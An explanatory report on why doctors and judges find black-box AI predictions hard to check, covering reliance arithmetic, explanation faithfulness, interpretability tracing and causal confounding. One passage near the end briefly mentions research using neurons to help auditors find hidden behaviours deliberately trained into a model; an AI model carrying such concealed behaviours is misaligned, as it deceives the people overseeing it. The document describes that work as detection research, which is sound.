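# Why black-box AI predictions are hard for people to check, and what an explanation must supply when time is short

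## What is a black-box prediction, and what does checking it involve?

A black-box prediction is the output of a model when people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Hospitals use such models to flag patients who may be getting worse, and American courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The model usually only makes a recommendation, and a doctor or judge makes the final decision, on the assumption that a person will catch the model's mistakes. This is difficult because the person has to tell wrong answers from right ones without knowing how the model arrived at them, and in an emergency may have only minutes or seconds.

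### One patient, two answers

Suppose a woman in her seventies arrives at an emergency department struggling to breathe. Two likely causes are pneumonia, an infection of the lung, and heart failure, in which the heart cannot pump well enough and fluid backs up into the lungs. They can look alike on a scan, but pneumonia needs antibiotics and heart failure needs drugs that clear the fluid.

The hospital has a model, which here means a mathematical function whose internal numbers (its parameters) a training program has adjusted to fit past cases. The input is the patient's data, such as the scan, blood results and age. The output is two scores, say 0.62 for pneumonia (answer A) and 0.38 for heart failure (answer B). The margin is the score for A minus the score for B, here 0.24, and because it is positive the doctor's screen shows "pneumonia". Saying that a model "prefers" A to B means only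 that this margin is positive. AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) summarises a randomised trial in which clinicians faced a similar choice. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused a patient's respiratory failure, and their baseline accuracy was 73%.

Many working systems produce a single score and act when it reaches a threshold. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied two Texas emergency departments where staff got an alert for sepsis (organ damage from the body's response to infection) once a patient's score reached 6. People choose the threshold, and moving it reduces one kind of error but increases another, without changing the model. *Artificial intelligence for detecting acute heart failure on chest CT*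 (Miger, Ørting and colleagues, 2026) tested three thresholds on one model in breathless emergency patients in Copenhagen. The middle threshold flagged 89% of the true cases (patients whose radiology report named heart failure) and correctly cleared 89% of the other patients. The threshold meant for ruling heart failure out flagged 97% of the true cases but correctly cleared only 74% of the others. The threshold meant for ruling it in flagged only 66% of the true cases but correctly cleared 96% of the others.

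At the middle threshold, that model disagreed with the radiologists on 26 of 232 scans, about 11%. Nineteen of these were false alarms, mostly in patients with acute lung disease, the same confusion as in the running example.

The same score can also mean different things in different places. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) looked for the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each of four American health systems. On a scale from 0 to 100, it ranged from 14 to 37. At those thresholds, a score of 30 would set off the alarm at two of the systems but not at the other two.

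### Secret models and complicated models

People call a model a "black box" when it is too complicated for anyone to understand or when its owner keeps it secret. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes these two problems, though some models have both.

The sepsis software shows that a model's secrecy and its complexity are independent. Its first version, as Wong and colleagues describe it, was a proprietary logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum of facts about the patient. Anyone with the weights could recompute a score with a calculator. The second version, which 731 hospitals were using by August 2025 according to its maker, Epic Systems, is also proprietary but adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, so publishing it would help much less. Google, by contrast, openly released MedGemma, a family of medical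 models. *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025) tests a version with 4 billion parameters and a 34-layer language component. Those parameters are public, but nobody can work out a diagnosis by reading them.

Publishing a model makes it no longer secret, but doesn't make it less complex. Rudin points out that people can still know which variables a complicated but open model uses and what general form its calculation takes. Outsiders may not even be able to run test cases on a secret model, however simple it is. An owner who wants to keep a model secret also has a reason to make it more complex, since a rival could reverse-engineer a very simple formula.

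A doctor using a prediction needs to know which inputs the model used. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to consider themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know this. The emergency doctor has the same problem with a fever. It is a reason to trust "pneumonia" more than the score suggests if the model never received the patient's temperature, but not if the model already counted it.

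### Accepting or overriding

In this report, checking means deciding whether to accept or override one AI answer about one case. Auditing a model before a hospital buys it is a different task, with more time and data available. The AI can be right or wrong, and the doctor can accept or override its answer, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Doctor accepts | Doctor overrides |
|---|---|---|
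| AI is right | Correct decision | Underreliance: a right answer thrown away |
| AI is wrong | Overreliance: a wrong answer let through | Correct decision, if there are only two answers |

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) explains that when there are two possible answers, the share of final decisions that are right is the share in which a person correctly accepts the AI's prediction plus the share in which they correctly override it.

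Discrimination is the ability to tell good AI answers from bad ones, and it is separate from a general readiness to agree. A doctor can avoid underreliance by accepting every answer, or avoid overreliance by overriding every answer, without using this ability. Discrimination is necessary for complementary performance, where the doctor and the AI together do better than either does alone.

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found ten that compare only the AI's answer with the final decision, as the table does. Another ten also consider what the person thought before seeing the AI's answer. The two methods differ when the doctor would have said "pneumonia" anyway and the AI wrongly says it too. The first method counts this as overreliance, while the second treats it as a mistake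 the doctor had already made, which is not evidence about reliance. The remaining two experiments assess whether the AI's influence on the person was helpful or harmful.

### When overriding pays

If an AI is right about 900 of 1,000 breathless patients, a doctor who accepts every answer will also be right about 900. To do better, the doctor has to correct more of the AI's 100 errors than they introduce by overruling its correct answers.

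| What the doctor does | AI errors overridden (of 100) | Correct answers overridden (of 900) | Final decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Checks well | 60 | 45 | 915 |
| Catches as many errors, with more false suspicions | 60 | 90 | 870 |
| Overrides 100 cases at random | 10 | 90 | 820 |

The doctors in the middle two rows each catch 60 of the AI's errors, but one improves on the AI and the other does worse than the AI alone. The only difference is that the second doctor overrides 45 more correct answers.

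The general rule takes three quantities. Let e be the AI's error rate, h the share of its errors that the doctor catches, and f the share of its correct answers that the doctor wrongly overrides. The final accuracy is then

(1 − e)(1 − f) + eh.

The first term counts right answers that survive the check and the second counts errors put right. Accepting everything gives 1 − e. Subtract that, and what the doctor adds is eh − (1 − e)f, so overriding pays only if

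eh > (1 − e)f.

At e = 0.1 this becomes h > 9f, which means the share of errors caught must be more than nine times the share of correct answers overridden. The good checker meets this condition (0.60 > 9 × 0.05 = 0.45), but the suspicious one does not (0.60 < 9 × 0.10 = 0.90).

The required ratio of h to f is (1 − e)/e, which rises steeply as the AI gets better. Suppose the doctor catches 60% of the AI's errors. If the AI errs in 30% of cases, the doctor can wrongly override a quarter of its correct answers and still improve accuracy slightly. At a 10% error rate, the doctor can wrongly override under 7%, and at 1%, about 0.6%. This is equivalent to requiring that more than half of all overrides be right. When the AI errs in 1% of cases, the doctor therefore needs evidence strong enough to raise the probability of an error from 1% to more than 50%. The check has to be more discriminating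 as errors become rarer, so acting on a vague feeling that something is off might help with a poor model but makes decisions worse with a good one.

Schoeffer and colleagues derive two further limits. A person who cannot tell the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones, so that h equals f, will not on average beat an AI that is right more than half the time. And with a 90% accurate AI, anyone who accepts fewer than 80% of its answers must do worse than the AI alone. In 1,000 cases, that person overrides more than 200 answers. At most 100 of those can be wrong, so more than 100 of the overrides reject correct answers.

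The rule treats all mistakes as equally bad. If letting a wrong answer through harmed patients five times as much as overriding a right one, the ratio needed at a 10% error rate would fall from 9 to 1.8, and the suspicious doctor would be doing the right thing. The rule also assumes there are only two possible answers, so that rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a case with 1,000 possible answers and an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Two people can both tell perfectly when the AI is right, and solve the problem themselves when it is wrong. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, reaches 82%, while Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, reaches 55%. They judge the AI's answers equally well, but Avery is better at finding the right answer after rejecting a wrong one.

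### Judging one case, judging a policy

If the doctor accepts the prediction "pneumonia" and the patient turns out to have heart failure, this counts as overreliance in the table of four outcomes. That does not mean the doctor made a bad decision.

Fok and Weld call that way of scoring outcome-graded reliance and find two faults in it. Nobody can apply it until the outcome is known, and it can give opposite verdicts on decisions that were identical when people made them. Suppose an AI recommends approving two loan applications with identical details, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. Relying on the AI was then right for the first loan and wrong for the second. Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which accepting the AI's recommendation is appropriate when one should expect the AI to do better than the person. In their extreme example, the person is right 60%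 of the time and the AI is right 99.999% of the time. An unsure person who defers to that AI has acted sensibly, even if the AI turns out to be wrong.

If the doctor's expectation rests only on past accuracy, the doctor will follow the same policy for every patient, and the doctor and the AI together can never do better than whichever of them is better alone. Details of the case can give the doctor a reason to treat patients differently. Experienced photographers override automatic exposure in snow because they know it fails there, and a doctor may know that this patient stopped taking her heart tablets last week. The AI's answer can also help the doctor decide how far to rely on it. At the rule-out threshold in the Copenhagen study, 98% of the model's "no heart failure" answers agreed with the radiologists but only 57% of its "heart failure" answers did, so a doctor short of time could reasonably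 accept the negatives and check the positives more closely.

Strategy grading also has a weakness. Fok and Weld acknowledge that people who misjudge their own accuracy relative to the AI's can follow the policy faithfully and still do worse.

Tallying outcomes can also point to the wrong remedy. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) raise this problem about published experiments. Suppose a doctor catches 30 of the AI's 100 errors but overrides 40 of its correct answers. The doctor then gets 890 cases right, fewer than the 900 the AI gets alone. Of the doctor's 110 mistakes, 70 are AI errors let through, so the doctor seems to trust the AI too much, yet would do better by accepting every answer. Guo and colleagues instead measure how often a person sides with the AI when the two disagree, then compare that person with an ideal decision-maker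 who sides with it equally often but picks the best cases for doing so. The person's shortfall is the loss from choosing the wrong cases. The ideal decision-maker may still lose by siding with the AI too often or too seldom, which is a separate loss with a different remedy.

### What an explanation can be good at

Software can attach an explanation to its answer, meant to help the doctor tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Three properties of explanations are easy to confuse.

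A faithful explanation correctly describes how the model reached its output. A plausible explanation sounds right to the reader, whether or not it is faithful. A verifiable explanation lets the reader check whether the answer is correct with less work than solving the problem alone.

The distinction between faithful and plausible explanations follows Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because a judge, for instance, would mistake it for the model's real reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls testing for faithfulness an open problem, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and their indirect tests can disagree. Verifiability concerns the patient more than the model. A note that the model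 gave heavy weight to the lower left lung might be faithful and still leave the doctor unsure whether this is pneumonia, whereas pointing to a test result that separates the two diagnoses could settle the question even if the model never used that result. Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they make this verification possible.

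## Why can't a person trace how the model chose A over B?

Some models are easy to trace. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed number, its weight, and adds up the results. Suppose the emergency doctor has a linear model that takes four findings, each present or absent, and the breathless woman has all four.

| Finding | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|
| Fever | +1.2 |
| Shadow on one side of the chest X-ray | +0.9 |
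| Swollen legs | −0.8 |
| Raised heart-strain marker in the blood | −0.5 |
| Total | +0.8 |

Positive numbers favour pneumonia (A) and negative numbers favour heart failure (B). The margin here is a difference between raw scores, which the model turns into percentages at the end. With two answers and a margin of m, the conversion is

probability of A = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)),

where exp(−m) is the number 2.718 raised to the power −m. A margin of zero gives 50%, and +0.8 gives 69%.

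A doctor can calculate exactly why this model chose pneumonia over heart failure. The fever and the shadow add 2.1, and the swelling and the marker subtract 1.3, which leaves a margin of 0.8 for pneumonia. The doctor can also work out that without the fever, the margin would be −0.4 and the model would favour heart failure at 60%. Fever adds 1.2 for every patient who has one, whatever else is wrong with them, so a doctor who has learned the four numbers can explain every answer the model gives.

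### What a hidden layer changes

A neural network computes intermediate quantities, called hidden units or neurons, between the inputs and the margin. Two of them are enough to make the model's choice hard to trace. In the small network below, each finding counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent.

h₁ = max(0, fever + shadow − 0.5 × legs − 0.5)

h₂ = max(0, legs + marker − 0.5 × fever − 0.5)

margin = 2 × h₁ − 1.2 × h₂

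The instruction "max(0, …)" replaces any negative result with zero. Without it, the three lines could be combined into one weighted sum, and the network would be a linear model again.

For the woman with all four findings, h₁ and h₂ both equal 1, so the margin is 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, the same as in the previous model. But there is no longer a single answer to how much the fever contributed.

| Patient's other findings | Margin with fever | Margin without fever | Effect of fever |
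|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow, swollen legs, marker | +0.8 | −1.8 | 2.6 |
| Shadow only | +3.0 | +1.0 | 2.0 |
| Swollen legs and marker, no shadow | −1.2 | −1.8 | 0.6 |

In the linear model, the last column would be 1.2 in every row. In this model, h₁ is zero for a patient with swollen legs and no shadow, with or without a fever, so the fever can affect the prediction only through h₂.

The contributions also no longer add up to the margin. Removing the woman's findings one at a time gives effects of +2.6 for the fever, +2.0 for the shadow, −2.2 for the legs and −1.2 for the marker. A patient with no findings has a margin of zero, so these effects should sum to her margin of 0.8, but they sum to 1.2. Dividing the 0.8 among the four findings requires a rule for sharing out their joint effects, which Shapley values and other summary methods provide.

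The doctor also has no ready names for h₁ and h₂, whereas every number in the linear model belonged to a finding that doctors already talk about. The training program adjusted the numbers until the outputs fitted past cases. It was not designed to make h₁ represent "signs of infection" or h₂ "signs of fluid", and any other mixture that fitted equally well would have done. If the input is an X-ray image, even the inputs have no useful names, because a radiologist can't interpret the brightness of a single pixel.

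### Rerunning the calculation and naming its parts

These are losses of two different properties. A model is simulatable if a person can rerun its calculation in a reasonable time, and decomposable if each of its parts has a meaning that a person can state. The four-term linear model is both. The two-unit network is simulatable, since a person can work through it with a pencil in a minute, but it isn't decomposable, because its hidden units have no agreed meaning. If Epic published its newer sepsis model, that model would be more or less decomposable but not simulatable, because a person could read any one of its small decision trees but couldn't add them all up at a bedside.

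Large networks have neither property. MedGemma has 4 billion parameters, and a person doing one multiplication a second, day and night, would need about 127 years to use each of them once. A language model repeats most of that work for every token (a word or piece of a word) it handles, so a model that size isn't simulatable. Researchers instead try to find which parts of the network mattered for a particular choice and work out what those parts mean.

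### How researchers trace one choice

One method splits the margin among the network's components. In the two-unit network the last step is a sum, so the margin divides exactly into +2.0 from h₁ and −1.2 from h₂. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. In one of its grammar tests, the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents".

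The method uses a matched sentence that reverses the preference, here "The parent". For each neuron, the researchers multiply the difference in its activation (its output value) between the two sentences by how much the margin moves per unit of that difference. They calculate the second number for all neurons at once by working backwards through the network from the margin. Steps like "max(0, …)" would normally stop the neurons' shares from adding up, so the researchers treat each step as a multiplier fixed at its value for that sentence. This makes the network linear for that one input, so the shares add up again.

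To test the result, Arora and colleagues kept the highest-scoring neurons and held all the others at their average values. About 100 neurons were enough to control the verb. Keeping about 200 preserved nearly all of the model's margin, and holding those 200 at their averages instead removed nearly all of it. The researchers chose the neurons using 300 matched pairs of sentences built from templates, whereas a doctor has one patient and no matched case for comparison. They also tried the method without pairs, comparing each neuron with zero, and reached the same conclusions.

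A component can account for a large share of the margin without representing what researchers think it does. They can test what it represents by swapping activations between two inputs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could have memorised the answer, Austin, or worked it out by way of Texas. The researchers suppressed the internal activity for Texas and switched on activity for California, which they had recorded from the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model then answered "Sacramento". The swap would have changed nothing if Texas had played no part in the calculation.

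Researchers have to find a step before they can swap it, and Lindsey and colleagues look for steps using attribution graphs. They first train a replacement network that imitates the original using 30 million "features", each active on few inputs and often matching a recognisable concept. For one prompt, they draw the active features as points and connect them with arrows showing how strongly each raised or lowered the next. They delete the weak connections, label features by reading texts that activate them, and group related features by hand. Whatever the replacement fails to reproduce goes into "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. Because the graph describes the replacement network, the researchers treat it as a hypothesis about the original model and test it by suppressing groups of features there.

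The researchers tried this on a diagnosis. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model's top answer was visual disturbances, a warning sign of preeclampsia (a dangerous blood-pressure disorder of pregnancy). The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, but features for it were active inside the model, driven mostly by the pregnancy and then by the blood pressure. Features for another possible diagnosis, disease of the gallbladder and bile ducts, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the top answer became decreased appetite, which fits the other diagnosis. This is close to what the emergency doctor would like to have, which is the two candidate diagnoses, the findings that favored preeclampsia, and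 a demonstration that the answer depended on the preeclampsia features.

Another case in the same work is closer to the running example, but the model's reasoning was harder to trace. A 45-year-old man had a month of worsening breathlessness and ankles that swelled by evening, and the model proposed asking about chest pain. Features for heart failure received input from the swelling and the breathlessness, as a doctor would expect. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden blockage of blood to the heart, were also active but had only weak input from any listed symptom. Asking about chest pain is a good way to distinguish the two conditions, but Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the graph whether the model had chosen the question for that reason.

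### Hours of work on a prompt of a few dozen words

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in the published cases, which are successes, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model did. They report that a trained person can spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes but usually needs one to two hours to understand the overall picture, and that experiments to confirm it take longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the work takes a few hours even for prompts of only tens of words.

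For a doctor with one minute, the tracing would have to be 60 to 120 times faster, not counting the time needed to confirm the result. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, a one-in-four success rate means four to eight hours of expert work per prompt explained. The prompts were also unusually easy. Lindsey and colleagues describe the pregnancy case as a textbook presentation with a clear-cut candidate diagnosis, and a real emergency record is longer and messier.

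Much of the labour goes into labelling and grouping features, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) describes a way to automate a good deal of it. A language model reads short descriptions of the features and sorts them into named groups. This costs about $0.05 for a small graph and $0.60 for a large one, and replaces work that can take a researcher one to two hours. The method found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one. Its groups were also about as easy to interpret as those made by people. For both kinds of group, a second language model given the group's description could pick out the texts that activate it about 82% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

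*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole sequence from tracing to written descriptions of groups of model components. It checks each description by having a language model use it to predict the group's measured effects. On the Dallas-type questions, machine-written descriptions of how a group affects the output did better than human ones, with an average correlation of 0.81 against 0.65. For descriptions of which inputs drive a group, the two scored about the same. However, the system groups components by how they behave across a set of related prompts, and a person still chooses the number of groups.

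These results show that tracing can take much less work, but the material was easy. Patel and colleagues used a model with 2 billion parameters and questions for which researchers already knew the intermediate step. On arithmetic, their labels were too coarse to capture structure that earlier work had found. They also ran the method on 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia and had another model pick the ten most promising graphs. Human reviewers found two of those ten interesting, and a doctor can't choose patients by whether their graphs will be interesting.

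A quicker approach is to skip the graph. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains language models to take in another model's activations and answer ordinary questions about them. A doctor could in principle ask which diagnoses were active inside the model. But the answer would come from a second black box, so the doctor would have to check it as well as the original prediction. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) points out that an oracle's plain answer doesn't show how certain the oracle is, and that oracles often answer even when their confidence is low. Asking them to state their confidence in words did not solve the problem.

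### Does a single neuron have a single meaning?

Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement network because they, like most of the field, thought the original's neurons mixed too many unrelated concepts to be interpreted. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The best-known example, from an early image model, responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Two measurements from 2023 supported the view that neurons are hard to read. In one small language model the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for readability, and an OpenAI project could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons even by its most generous measure.

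Nick Cammarata, who started that OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed the old view in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that early results misled the field because of weak tools and flaws in the design of early networks. The essay counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation separately, as "poles". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures turned out to be extensions of one idea. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that letter pair. Cammarata says the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word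 post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

The 90% depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges, and on how weak an activation must be to be left out of the count. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic in November, shows how much the definition of a job matters. It describes a neuron that is active both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The older test is based on what activates a neuron, so it counts this one as mixing unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap look at what a neuron adds to the model's output, and this one adds "John" in both cases. By that test, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a single fact usually depends on many neurons, though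 most of those neurons represent concepts related to it.

Some of the evidence depends less on definitions. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a Goodfire study that Cammarata co-wrote, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave a judge model written descriptions of neurons. Using only a neuron's description, the judge distinguished text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Near misses would be harder to reject than random text, but a neuron with no coherent function should fail even this easier test. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, the studied model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They concede that some neurons are polysemantic.

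Critics doubt that this amounts to understanding a model. In the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings. The objection most relevant to tracing is the number of neurons involved. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay on fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed for each token was about 20 times higher.

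Cammarata and the critics can both be right. The 2026 work gives good reason to think that most neurons have a meaning someone can state, although much of it is only weeks old and comes from two companies. That would restore much of decomposability. It would do little for simulatability, because a person would still have to follow how all those neurons combine, and each new, larger model has more of them.

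### What readable neurons would change for the doctor

The main gain would be that researchers could label a model's neurons once, before the hospital installs it, and reuse the labels for every patient. Software could then calculate how much each labeled neuron contributed to the margin between pneumonia and heart failure, so no expert would have to work through a graph while the patient waits. The calculation would also use the actual model, without a replacement network or its error nodes.

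The doctor would still face a long list of contributions. Choosing between "is" and "are" took about 100 neurons, and a diagnosis is unlikely to take fewer. Nobody can weigh 100 labelled contributions in a minute, particularly when the effect of each depends on the others, as the effect of the fever did. Something would have to shorten the list, and the doctor would have to trust that it had left out nothing important.

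People who examine models in advance have more time, and so far they have gained the most. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had added to a model. The neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Anthropic's interpretability team has also shifted towards practical uses like these. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full account of how models work, but now puts more effort into safety problems it can help with within about 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour and finding its causes.

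Even with a perfect trace, the doctor couldn't be sure whether this woman has pneumonia or heart failure. Every step of the linear model at the start can be traced, and its answer for her is pneumonia at 69%. If its percentages are calibrated, meaning that they match how often its answers turn out right, then 31 of every 100 patients with the same four findings have heart failure, even though their traces are identical to those of the 69 with pneumonia.

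## How does a statistical pattern differ from a causal reason?

The four-term linear model adds 1.2 to the margin whenever a patient has a fever. Training produced that number because fever and pneumonia often occurred together in past records. It would have produced the same number whether fever caused pneumonia, pneumonia caused fever, or something else caused both. For many predictions the causal direction makes no difference, but a hospital that ignores it can send the wrong patients home.

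### Observing and intervening

An association describes how often things occur together. It is usually expressed as a conditional probability, P(Y | X), the probability of Y among cases with X. This equals the probability of X and Y together divided by the probability of X. Suppose 1,000 breathless patients come to the emergency department and 400 of them have pneumonia. Of the 1,000, 200 have a fever, and 140 of those 200 have pneumonia, so P(pneumonia | fever) is 140/200, or 70%.

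An intervention changes something instead of observing it. P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y if someone brings X about. If nurses put all 1,000 patients in hot baths until their temperatures rose, 400 of them would still have pneumonia, so P(pneumonia | do(high temperature)) is only 40%. A fever is good evidence of pneumonia, but warming people doesn't infect their lungs, and lowering a fever with paracetamol doesn't cure pneumonia.

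The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Causal Models* (2018) defines an intervention as setting a variable by a process that overrides its usual causes without interfering with the rest of the system. Randomised trials aim to do this. When a coin flip decides who gets a drug, a patient's education and health insurance no longer influence who takes it, so they can't explain why the people who took it did better.

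*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) arranges questions in three levels. Questions about association are at the bottom because they require no causal information. Questions about intervention come next, and counterfactual questions, about what would have happened if someone had acted differently, are at the top. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places supervised learning, in which a program fits a model to past cases with known answers, on the bottom level. Most diagnostic models come from supervised learning.

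### A correct prediction that would kill patients

Suppose that, without intensive care, pneumonia kills 20% of patients who have asthma and 10% of those who don't. Doctors know that asthmatics are vulnerable, so they send all of them to intensive care, which cuts their death rate to 8%. Everyone else gets ordinary care.

| | Care in the records | Deaths in the records | Deaths without intensive care |
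|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with asthma | Intensive | 8% | 20% |
| Other patients | Ordinary | 10% | 10% |

A model trained on these records to predict death will learn that asthma goes with survival, and it will be right. A training program typically works by reducing a penalty, and a common one is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Out of every 1,000 asthmatics in the records, 80 died. If the model gives each of them a probability p of dying, its average penalty is

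−0.08 × ln(p) − 0.92 × ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.08. At 8% the penalty is 0.279, and at 20% it is 0.334. The second figure is the one a doctor needs before sending an asthmatic home, and training pushes the model away from it. Testing the model on records held back from training wouldn't reveal a problem either, because the same doctors treated those patients in the same way.

Suppose the hospital uses the model to pick low-risk patients to treat at home. Asthmatics look safer than average, so the hospital sends many of them home, and of every 1,000 sent home, 200 die instead of 80. The hospital needed P(death | asthma, do(send home)), which is 20%, but the model estimated P(death | asthma), which is 8%.

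Giving the model each patient's treatment as an extra input would not fix this. The records contain no asthmatics who went without intensive care, so their death rate without it can't be calculated. A few exceptions could make the records misleading. Suppose doctors had kept 50 asthmatics out of intensive care because their pneumonia was very mild, and two of them died. The records would then show a death rate of 4% without intensive care and about 8% with it, which would make intensive care look dangerous. Severity is a confounder here because it influences both who gets intensive care and who dies.

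In these records, asthma indirectly helps people survive by getting them into intensive care. But this effect depends on the decision the hospital now wants to base on the model.

### The pattern in real records

A version of this nearly reached patients in the 1990s. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe a large American project that used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing gives 0.5.)

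The project also tried a less accurate system that learned readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of death. The reason was the same as in the invented example: asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the pattern too. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthmatics, but decided against using the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also get aggressive treatment and so look safe to send home. The project instead chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that anyone could see and change.

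Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% had died. The model adds up one curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. Its AUC of 0.857 was slightly better than those of the less readable methods they compared. It learned the asthma pattern again, and also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease and to those with a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had not noticed. The researchers suspect that these patients also get earlier and more aggressive care, but say that someone would have to investigate before changing the model.

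Removing a pattern is easier than finding the right number to replace it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) demonstrates a tool for editing such models. In its example, the edit gives asthmatics an average risk, which the paper calls conservative because their real risk may be higher. In the invented hospital, if one patient in ten has asthma, the average death rate in the records is 9.8%. The edited model would no longer rank asthmatics as unusually safe, but it would still put their risk at less than half the 20% they would face at home. That 20% isn't in the records, so it has to come from doctors' knowledge or a trial.

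Whether the asthma pattern is an error depends on what the model is used for. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unedited model a good one for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under their usual care. The same model needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

### X-ray models that recognise the hospital

A model that reads images can learn from information that nobody thought of as an input. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. As a result, about 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the images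 without pneumonia. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia.

The networks could easily have used the hospital as a cue, since a network trained to identify which of the two hospitals took an X-ray was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each. The hospital is a confounder, since it influences both how the image looks and how likely the patient is to have pneumonia. Its effect appears when the network trained on both hospitals' images is tested on different sets of images.

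| Test images | AUC for pneumonia |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH mixed together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana, a hospital network new to the model | 0.815 |

The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 looks like a failure to cope with a new place. But the model did no better within Mount Sinai, where every image came from the same hospital and the cue was useless for telling patients apart. The 0.931 was a poor measure of how well the model read lungs in the first place. (The Indiana figure is also uncertain, because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia.)

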